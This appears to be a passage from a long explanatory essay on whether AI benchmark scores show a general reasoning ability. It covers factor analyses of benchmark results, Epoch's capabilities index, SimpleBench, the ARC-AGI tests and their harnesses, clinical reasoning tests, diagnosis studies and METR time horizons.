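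A second component was just large enough to distinguish from chance. Its weights were positive for tests where a model acts as an agent, by doing office tasks, operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative for tests of vision and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

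Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models were strong at that but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If developers could only raise one general ability, we would not expect a company's priorities to show up in its models' scores. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 later showed a similar pattern, when each outscored the other on a different hard exam.

### Why two different worlds give the same scores

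A large first principal component could come from a single ability, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, or from separate work on each skill, which it calls the "contingent" world.

Suppose three developers, with small, medium and large budgets, release models on the same day. In the deep world, each developer spends its whole budget on one general ability, and the models score 27%, 50% and 73% in each of mathematics, law and programming. In the contingent world, each developer divides its budget equally among three teams, one for each subject. If the money buys the same improvements, the scores are identical in both worlds, every correlation is 1 and the first component accounts for all the variance.

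If the third developer closes its law team, its model's law score stays at 73% in the deep world, because the general ability still supports it, but drops in the contingent world to whatever the model learns without the team. We can't tell which world we are in from a table of finished models' scores unless we also know how each developer spent its money, and developers keep most of that secret.

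Claudiness is a rare case where outsiders have a rough idea of a developer's priorities. Epoch treats it as only a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because the component is weak and borderline significant.

### Release date, size and shared data

Later models are better at nearly everything, so test scores will correlate highly across a sample that includes both old and new models, whatever the reason for the improvement. Epoch points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, which were released six years apart. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2.

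Krakauer measured this effect by fitting a straight line through each test's scores over time. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8k scores and 72% in GPQA scores. If nothing else linked these two tests, date alone would produce a correlation of

√(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58

He then subtracted the trend, leaving only how far each model was above or below the level expected for its date. All ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that were ahead of their time on one test were therefore usually ahead on the others. Release date can't be the whole explanation, but differences in developers' budgets could still explain the pattern, because a company that can afford to train a better model than its rivals in mathematics can probably afford to do so in programming too.

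Computing power raises the same difficulty. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, examined the role of model size, meaning the number of parameters. It used scores from 4,395 open models on a public leaderboard, covering 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of items as people swap them.

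The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. The adjusted figure is about the same as the usual figure for people, and it is fairer to compare than the raw one because psychologists normally compare people of the same age. A group of seven- and fifteen-year-olds would show inflated correlations for much the same reason as a group of small and large models.

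Kearns goes further and argues that the apparent general factor is a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as sarcasm, and the third on following a situation through several steps.

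However, this model both added size and converted the scores with an S-shaped curve like the one in the item response formula. Kearns also ran a version with the conversion but without size, and it split the factor almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion must therefore have produced the split. Kearns's method also allows the factors to correlate with each other, so three factors could still have a common cause.

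A general factor can be closely tied to model size and still be real. If making a model larger improves its reasoning in general, we would expect it to get better at both counting and detecting sarcasm. We would expect the same if a larger model has room for more separate skills. Controlling for size removes the shared improvement that both explanations are meant to account for.

Kearns also ran a more useful test of construct validity, checking whether scores on some tasks could predict scores on another. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated models' abilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of models to fit the relationship between those abilities and the omitted task, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's factors, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the first two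 could easily be due to chance, but both did better than size on all 19 tasks. A model's other scores therefore contain information about its performance on a new task that its size doesn't. However, all the tasks were multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so the test only covered prediction between similar tasks.

The number of factors also depends on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes eight factors, including document reading, truthfulness and social judgement, and finds that extra parameters make little difference to seven of them. It attributes high scores mostly to a match between the training data and the skill. These findings support the piecemeal reading less strongly than they appear to, because the analysis used varimax, a procedure that rearranges the factors so that each test depends mainly on one of them. If there is a general factor, varimax tends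 to divide it among the others.

Shared training data could also make scores on different exams correlate. Most developers use overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer that cleans this text better may produce models that score higher in history, medicine and law. Similarly, if students read different amounts of the same library, their scores across subjects would correlate strongly even if they all reasoned equally well.

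Finally, the correlations depend on which tests and models are included. Researchers prefer tests that current models can partly solve, and developers then work to improve on the tests that become popular. The analyses also include only models with enough published scores, which leaves out many specialised systems. Including systems like AlphaGo, which plays Go well but can't answer law exam questions, would lower the correlations.

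### How Epoch AI builds a single index

A large first component at least makes it reasonable to summarise a model with one number. Ho and colleagues do this with their version of the item response formula. They used 1,324 scores, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

Models that took different sets of tests can still be compared if the sets overlap. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, test B connects them. A program adjusts the estimates of every model's capability and every test's difficulty together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

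A single number per model does not predict every score accurately. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues also note that the method is arbitrary in one way, because splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its influence on the index without adding any questions.

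Epoch AI now publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The zero and the size of a point are both arbitrary, but Epoch says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

### The problem of equal units

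Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He accepts that benchmarks can show which of two models is better. But we need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement to say how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such units, and that the index gets its units from an assumption about the shape of a curve.

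On Epoch's S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and going from 88% to 95% are both gains of one unit in capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the first gain would be more than three times the second. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100%, and that it fitted the data slightly better, accounting for 86.8% of the variation instead of 86.4%. We can't determine from the scores which curve is right, or therefore how the two gains compare.

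Lewis concedes that this makes little difference overall. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so most reasonable curves would produce a similar chart. He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that from April 2024 the best models improved by 0.69 units a year on the index, up from 0.35. Around that time, developers began training models to reason at length, and researchers began publishing many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.

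According to Lewis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the new tests happen to focus on what the new models do best, the index could speed up even if average progress across all abilities were steady. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the formula might have adjusted correctly for the sharper tests. In Ho and colleagues' own simulations, their method for detecting an acceleration also reported one in 38% of the cases where none had occurred.

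The same progress can look very different depending on the unit. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reports time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes was larger than all previous progress combined, but it amounted to about 1.3 doublings. Epoch's index rises roughly in line with the number of doublings, so steady progress on the index corresponds to roughly exponential growth in minutes.

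Lewis prefers a scale on which each doubling of time counts equally, because people also take disproportionately longer as tasks get harder for them. A child working out a multiplication table may need a hundred times as long as an adult who knows it by heart, but few people would say that the adult is a hundred times as good at mathematics. This example makes the minutes scale look implausible as a measure of ability, but it doesn't prove that doublings are equal steps.

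The problem affects Aschenbrenner's forecast, which relies on another large increase in computing power improving models about as much as the last one did. The sizes of two improvements can be compared only on a scale with equal units, and nobody has shown that school grades or Epoch's index have them. The forecast could still be right about what models can do, but the size of past gains on these scales can't support it.

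The choice of units also affects the evidence for a general factor. Kearns's dominant factor split into three when the scores were transformed with a different curve, even though the models' answers were the same. Rank correlations avoid this problem because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the models. Epoch's median of 0.73 is therefore safer evidence that models' abilities are correlated than Krakauer's 90% or Kearns's 72%, although the same doubts about release dates, budgets and the choice of tests apply to it.

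### What an unfamiliar task would add

Epoch's proposed test is the closest substitute for a training experiment on the leading models. Researchers would give the models an uncontaminated task unlike anything developers have trained for, and check whether scores on it correlate with the first component.

In the deep world, the new task should correlate with the first component about as strongly as an established benchmark does. In the contingent world, the correlation should be close to zero, since work on other subjects wouldn't help. The comparison would have to use models of similar age and size, because newer and larger models are generally better, which could produce a correlation in either world.

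If test scores showed a correlation of 0.7 across 12 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, which is enough to rule out zero. Measuring the strength of the correlation would take more models. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.5 would take about 40, and there are rarely that many independent models of the same generation.

The choice of task matters more than the number of models. A task so easy that every model succeeds, or so hard that every model fails, would hide a correlation. A single strange task could also give a misleading answer because of something like an awkward format, so several unrelated ones would be better. Researchers should commit to publishing the results before they see them, so that successes are as visible as failures.

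Such a task stops being unfamiliar once developers start training for it, so only earlier scores can show a more general improvement.

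## Tests of basic reasoning that need no schooling

Several groups have built tests like the one Epoch AI proposed, using problems that ordinary people can solve without schooling. Textbooks and past exams help little with such problems, so if models had improved only at exams, their scores on these tests should stay low.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, supplied a theory for such tests in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thought skill at a fixed task was a poor measure of this because a developer can produce it by building in more knowledge or supplying more practice. His measure therefore compares the skill a system gains with the knowledge and experience it needed, and gives more credit when the new tasks are less like the ones it has practised.

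By this definition, the student in Sutskever's example who practised for only 100 hours is much more intelligent than the one who needed 10,000, but their contest scores can't show it. A test designer can avoid this problem by setting tasks that nobody has practised and that require only knowledge everyone has.

### Melting ice cubes and falling vegetables

SimpleBench, a set of everyday puzzles, is the best-known test of this kind in ordinary language. Its questions cover space, time and social behaviour, and some are trick questions. Only ten are public. Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* reproduces one in which Beth puts ice cubes in a frying pan. She adds four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, an unstated number at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while an egg is frying in the pan. The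 test-taker must work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

The right answer is 0, because ice melts in a hot frying pan. But the question looks like an exercise about averages. Four minutes at an average of five cubes a minute makes 20 cubes, so Beth must have added 11 in the third minute. Both 20 and 11 are among the six options.

Philip, the YouTube presenter who started the project, gives another example in Freethink's *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables still on it. In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered one or two, apparently because they focused on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Philip argued that language models model language rather than reality, so they fail when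 the wording doesn't lead to the answer.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions and each model answers all of them five times. The prompt tells the model to pick the "most realistic answer", which is a useful hint for someone about to do arithmetic with melting ice. Guessing would give 17%. These scores come from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* and, for the two 2026 models, from a June newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko:

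| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | 2024 | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 2024 | 27.5% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable | 2026 | 81.9% |

The 2024 results fit the narrow reading. GPT-4o got about 95% of grade school word problems right but did barely better than guessing on SimpleBench. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because early SimpleBench scores were low partly by design. SimpleBench's makers, like those of Humanity's Last Exam, wrote questions meant to be hard for models of the time.

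o3-mini is an interesting exception to the upward trend. It was far better than o1-preview at competition mathematics, but its SimpleBench score was 19 points lower. Improvement in mathematics can evidently happen without improvement in everyday reasoning. o3-mini was also a small model, so it may have lacked ordinary knowledge about the world.

Since then, scores on the test have risen along with exam scores. Leaked answers can't explain much of the rise because nearly all the questions are private, but practice on similar trick questions might. Philip suggested in 2024 that developers could use failures like these to improve their training data.

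### How good is the human baseline?

The SimpleBench team puts the human average at 83.7%, which is just above Claude Fable's score. Only nine people took part. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which makes 225 answers. If every answer were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) = 0.025

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 5 points either way, so the average for people like these could be anywhere from 79% to 89%. Claude Fable's 81.9% is well inside that range. (No whole number of right answers out of 225 gives exactly 83.7%, so the true count must have been slightly different, or some answers counted for more than others.)

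The real margin is wider, because 25 answers from one person aren't independent. If people's success rates vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, a sample of nine people would have a margin of about 7 points. The choice of people also affects the average. In 2024, Philip reported an average of 92% from a handful of people who took the full test, and described them as more motivated and curious than average. According to Hugging Face's *Simple Bench Public*, the team couldn't afford to recruit enough volunteers for a robust average.

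Some later models may have passed the human baseline. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%, all from a copy of the leaderboard dated 8 September 2026. But Tabbit marks these figures as unverified, and the introduction on SimpleBench's site still lists Claude Fable, at 81.9%, as the top model, so the 86.6% has no reliable source. Even if it is right, it is only three points above the human average, which would show that the large gap of 2024 has closed but not that the model beats ordinary people.

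### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's own tests avoid language altogether. They use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can move or collide, and basic geometry. There are now three versions:

| Version | Task | Results for people | Results for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% in 2020, 97.5% in July 2026 |
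| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several rules or steps to combine | At least two people solved every puzzle | 24% in the 2025 competition, 90.4% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | At least two people finished every game | Under 1% in March 2026, 99.9% in September |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition, gives the figures for people on the first two versions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the two July scores, both for Claude Opus 5. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

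The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accepts that models have become better at reasoning since 2024, but suspects that some of the later gains came from practice. A developer can have a model invent new grid puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train it on the successful ones, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the newest version of the test, that it believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

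The ARC Prize Foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's files store each colour as a number, and the prompt doesn't mention ARC or which number means which colour. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct code, so its training data must have included ARC puzzles. This doesn't prove that Google deliberately trained the model on them, because the public puzzles and the colour code have been online for years. It also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score.

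### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to try to stay ahead of such practice. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but nobody explains what these controls do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic move, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on knowing that green means "go".

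The designers also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the designers made sure their rules overlapped little with those of the public games.

The score rewards players who learn quickly. If a typical person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

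S = (h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. The test stops a model at five times the person's number of actions, where finishing the level earns only 4%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

In 2026 the foundation changed how it sets h, the number of actions a typical person takes to finish a level. At first, h was the number that the second-best player took. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could make h unfairly low, so the foundation switched to the median number of actions among players who finished the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a model can be slow on one level and still earn a perfect total.

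It reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a point. The effect could be much larger for a model close to human speed. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15, a model that takes 15 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The choice of baseline may therefore explain part of the gap between a good score and a perfect one.

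The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize counted 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The private games are harder, so a person given a random game is more likely to fail than to finish it.

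### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could get this score by matching people on the first level of about one in every 13 five-level games and completing no other levels. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, although both were excellent at university-level science and mathematics.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of the two models' games for failures. Most often, the models identified what a key did but not why it mattered. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six moves that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to aim the bucket to copy a pattern. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Breakout or Frogger, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Sometimes they won a level by luck.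 Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character, then made no progress on the next level, where the real rule mattered.

Relying on half-remembered games instead of observing is very close to what the narrow reading predicts. If models had kept failing the games while their exam scores rose, the games would now be the best evidence for that reading.

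Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within months. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% by the start of June, according to an ARC Prize note reposted in Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a different one. Scores in the second harness can hardly rise further, so only the standard one can still distinguish between newer models.

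### What the two harnesses do

A model doesn't automatically remember what it was thinking on its previous move, so the harness has to decide what to give back to it. The standard harness returns only the model's visible replies, in which it can write notes to itself. The other one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when the game gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

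| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost perfectly at every setting when its reasoning was kept. When the reasoning was discarded, it did worse at low effort than with no hidden reasoning, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

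OpenAI had noticed the problem earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company turned on the same two features. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol finished all six with the features on.

The two settings contain no information about ARC games, so this is unusually good evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that models sometimes fail because they lack memory or tools. Chollet accepted this reasoning. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings that every customer can use and rules out software made for the benchmark. He grants that comparing companies that use different settings may be unfair.

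A harness, or software built around a model, can greatly raise the model's score when it is made for the benchmark. The foundation hired researchers to design harnesses for a few public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The designers had built part of the solution into the harness, so it helped only where their ideas fit the game.

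The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a human player remembers the previous move. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. Memory settings account for only part of the improvement, because the best score in the standard harness still rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline excludes people who gave up before finishing the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they won.

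### Did Astra practise on similar games?

On the piecemeal reading, scores should stay near zero until developers begin to train for a test, and then jump. ARC-AGI-3 became well known in March, and its 25 public games have been free to play since then. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both improved sharply within months. The foundation had warned that a developer could raise scores by training on large numbers of imitation games, without improving anything else. Its report on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did so.

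Some facts suggest instead that GPT-6 Astra reasons better in general. Memory of the public games would help little with private games whose rules are different. Playing many imitation games could teach a model how to explore an unknown game, but it would still have to discover the rules of each new one, and Astra did this in fewer moves than people. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to a compact set of rules and positions, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do. Astra was also much better than earlier models at research mathematics, a very different task. This is consistent with a general improvement in reasoning, although OpenAI surely trained it for mathematics too.

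Chollet's definition of intelligence counts all the experience a system needed to acquire a skill, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken within the game. A model that had played ten million similar games would get the same score as a model that had played none if they used the same number of moves. The score therefore measures intelligence in Chollet's sense only if we know how the model prepared, and outsiders don't know this for the leading models.

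Many of the human players must have had preparation too, from years of playing video games, and the foundation didn't select for or against this. If Astra did practise exploring strange games, the improvement would be general if the practice also made the model better at finding its way around an unfamiliar office program, and narrow if it helped only with coloured grids. Nobody has published that comparison.

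ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop also said there wasn't enough evidence to call Astra AGI. The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result.

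### Tests from the psychology clinic

The tests that psychologists use to examine patients are useful here because most developers have little reason to train models for them. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh adapted three of these tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and gave them to ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Raven's matrices show a three-by-three pattern with one piece missing, and the test taker works out what belongs there. In the spatial working memory test, the taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the taker matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After five right answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses taken, so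 someone who needs eight gets 0.63.

Eleven people took the box and card tests, and nine took a version of Raven's matrices that uses letters and symbols in place of shapes. When the tests were in text, the best models did at least as well as the people. On the symbolic matrices, people chose the right option 43% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5 and 69% for Grok 4 Fast. The symbolic version was hard for everyone. People in an earlier study got 81% on ordinary picture matrices.

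The models did much worse with pictures. On the harder box test, which has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, several models scored close to zero when given only an image. People averaged 0.88 on the same version. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score on the easier picture version but averaged 0.79 on the harder one, and its scores varied widely between identical runs. When GPT-5 got a written description along with the picture, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, though the text contained no new information.

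The models also had a complete record of their earlier moves, so they didn't need to remember anything. People given such a record averaged 0.98 on the box test, because the hard part for people is remembering which boxes they have opened. The weaker models still chose boxes that didn't exist, which is mostly a failure to read the picture. The better models more often reopened boxes that they should have known were empty, which is a failure of reasoning.

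These results suggest that models can reason about more than school subjects, but that a model able to solve a problem in words may not be able to solve the same problem in another form.

The paper's factor analysis of 156 models left out the clinical tests, so the evidence on those tests comes from only ten models. These models' average scores on the clinical tests and on standard benchmarks had a correlation of 0.86 (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 0.97). All ten models came out within a year of one another, so release date can't explain much of the correlation.

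This gives some support to the view that models reason better in general, since a developer is unlikely to pay to improve a model's skill at finding tokens in boxes. The separate tests give weaker support. Scores on the picture matrices had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09) but a strong one with ARC-AGI-2 (0.87, from just six models). Reasoning about pictures may be partly a separate skill. A developer with a larger budget may also have improved how well its models read images, along with everything else.

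The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and for models. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's. The other eight models matched people little or not at all, or tended to do better where people did worse. The strongest models of 2025 were thus closer to the human order of difficulty than the models that took the Gaokao in 2024.

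### Easy logic that people get wrong

Intelligent people fail some very short logic problems, so failing a simple test doesn't prove that a model can't reason. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best known of these problems in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule to be tested is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

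In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Typically only about one person in ten gets the right answer.

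People do far better when the content is familiar. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to check a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed a beer, a soft drink and two ages. About three-quarters of the students correctly chose the cards for the beer drinker and the underage person, but almost none solved the version with letters and numbers. Psychologists call this a content effect. Another example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. Many people accept it because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises.

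In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested models for the same effect, using Wason's cards, arguments like the one about roses, and simple inferences between sentences. Models, like people, were more accurate when the logic agreed with common knowledge about the world. They resembled people least on Wason's cards, where large models did much better than people and made different mistakes.

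Researchers also sometimes overestimate what people can do. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* argues that this happened in earlier comparisons of how well people and models understand short puzzle statements. People and the weaker models had particular trouble with the same questions, those where a reader might reasonably infer something the text doesn't say. Some trick questions are like this, and a wrong answer to one may come from a sensible guess about what the questioner meant.

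Because of content effects, a large drop in score on unfamiliar wording doesn't prove that a model can't reason. When researchers disguised the words in the block puzzles, o1-preview's score fell by 45 points. The scores of Griggs and Cox's students fell by more than that when letters and numbers replaced the beer and the ages, yet nobody concludes that the students can't reason. The comparison isn't exact, because catching someone who breaks a rule may be easier than testing whether a rule is true.

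## Results on professional work and research

Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts the performance that the test's users care about. Psychologists call that performance the criterion. The SAT has some criterion validity because it helps predict college grades. An employer would learn little from Wason's card task, because most people who fail it manage perfectly well at work. For language models, the criterion is useful work, such as a correct diagnosis, a working program or the solution to an open problem.

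High scores have been a poor guide to usefulness before. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. GPT-4's exam results also came well before comparable results at work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the length of software task, in human working time, that each model could complete about half the time:

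| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-4 could pass the bar exam when it could complete only programming tasks that take a programmer about four minutes. No model could complete tasks that take a full working day until almost three years later, and then it succeeded only half the time. GPT-4's programming contest rating, which was below the 5th percentile, would have been a better indicator of this limitation than its bar exam result.

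The exam gains came before the gains at work, but that is weak evidence that the exam gains predicted the work gains. Nearly every score was rising in 2023, so nearly any of them would have risen before performance at work did. By 2025 the exams were also too easy to show how much better GPT-5 was than its predecessors. A better check would compare models of about the same age to see whether the ones with higher exam scores also do better at the same job.

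### Two studies of diagnosis

Medicine comes closest to such a check, because researchers can give the same cases to models, doctors and patients. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to medical interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

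When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The models clearly had the medical knowledge, so the problem was in the conversations. People left out symptoms, and sometimes they didn't choose the right condition when a model suggested it. The users were only partly at fault, since a good doctor asks about what a patient hasn't mentioned. A medical exam doesn't test that skill, because the question already contains all the facts that matter.

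Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests to get the facts. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO made the right diagnosis 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, although the physicians could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

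The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bean and colleagues assigned people at random, so their study shows how access to a chatbot affected the public's decisions, but only for models from 2024 and invented cases. Microsoft's study shows that a system can choose its own questions and still diagnose better than generalists. However, every question in a simulated case gets a clear answer, which a frightened patient may not give. The journal's cases are also unusual ones that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist, although the emergency cases partly address that objection.

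Neither study measured whether anyone's health improved. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign real patients to doctors with and without the system, then track the patients' health.

### How METR measures time horizons

The task lengths in Lee's table come from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because nobody knew what benchmark scores meant for real work. They timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took from a second to many hours. They then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is

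P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time that a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. If h is 10 hours and a is 0.86, the model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, but reaches 98% only on tasks of about six and a half minutes. METR (2026) says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and warns that its tests have too few tasks to measure horizons at 99%.

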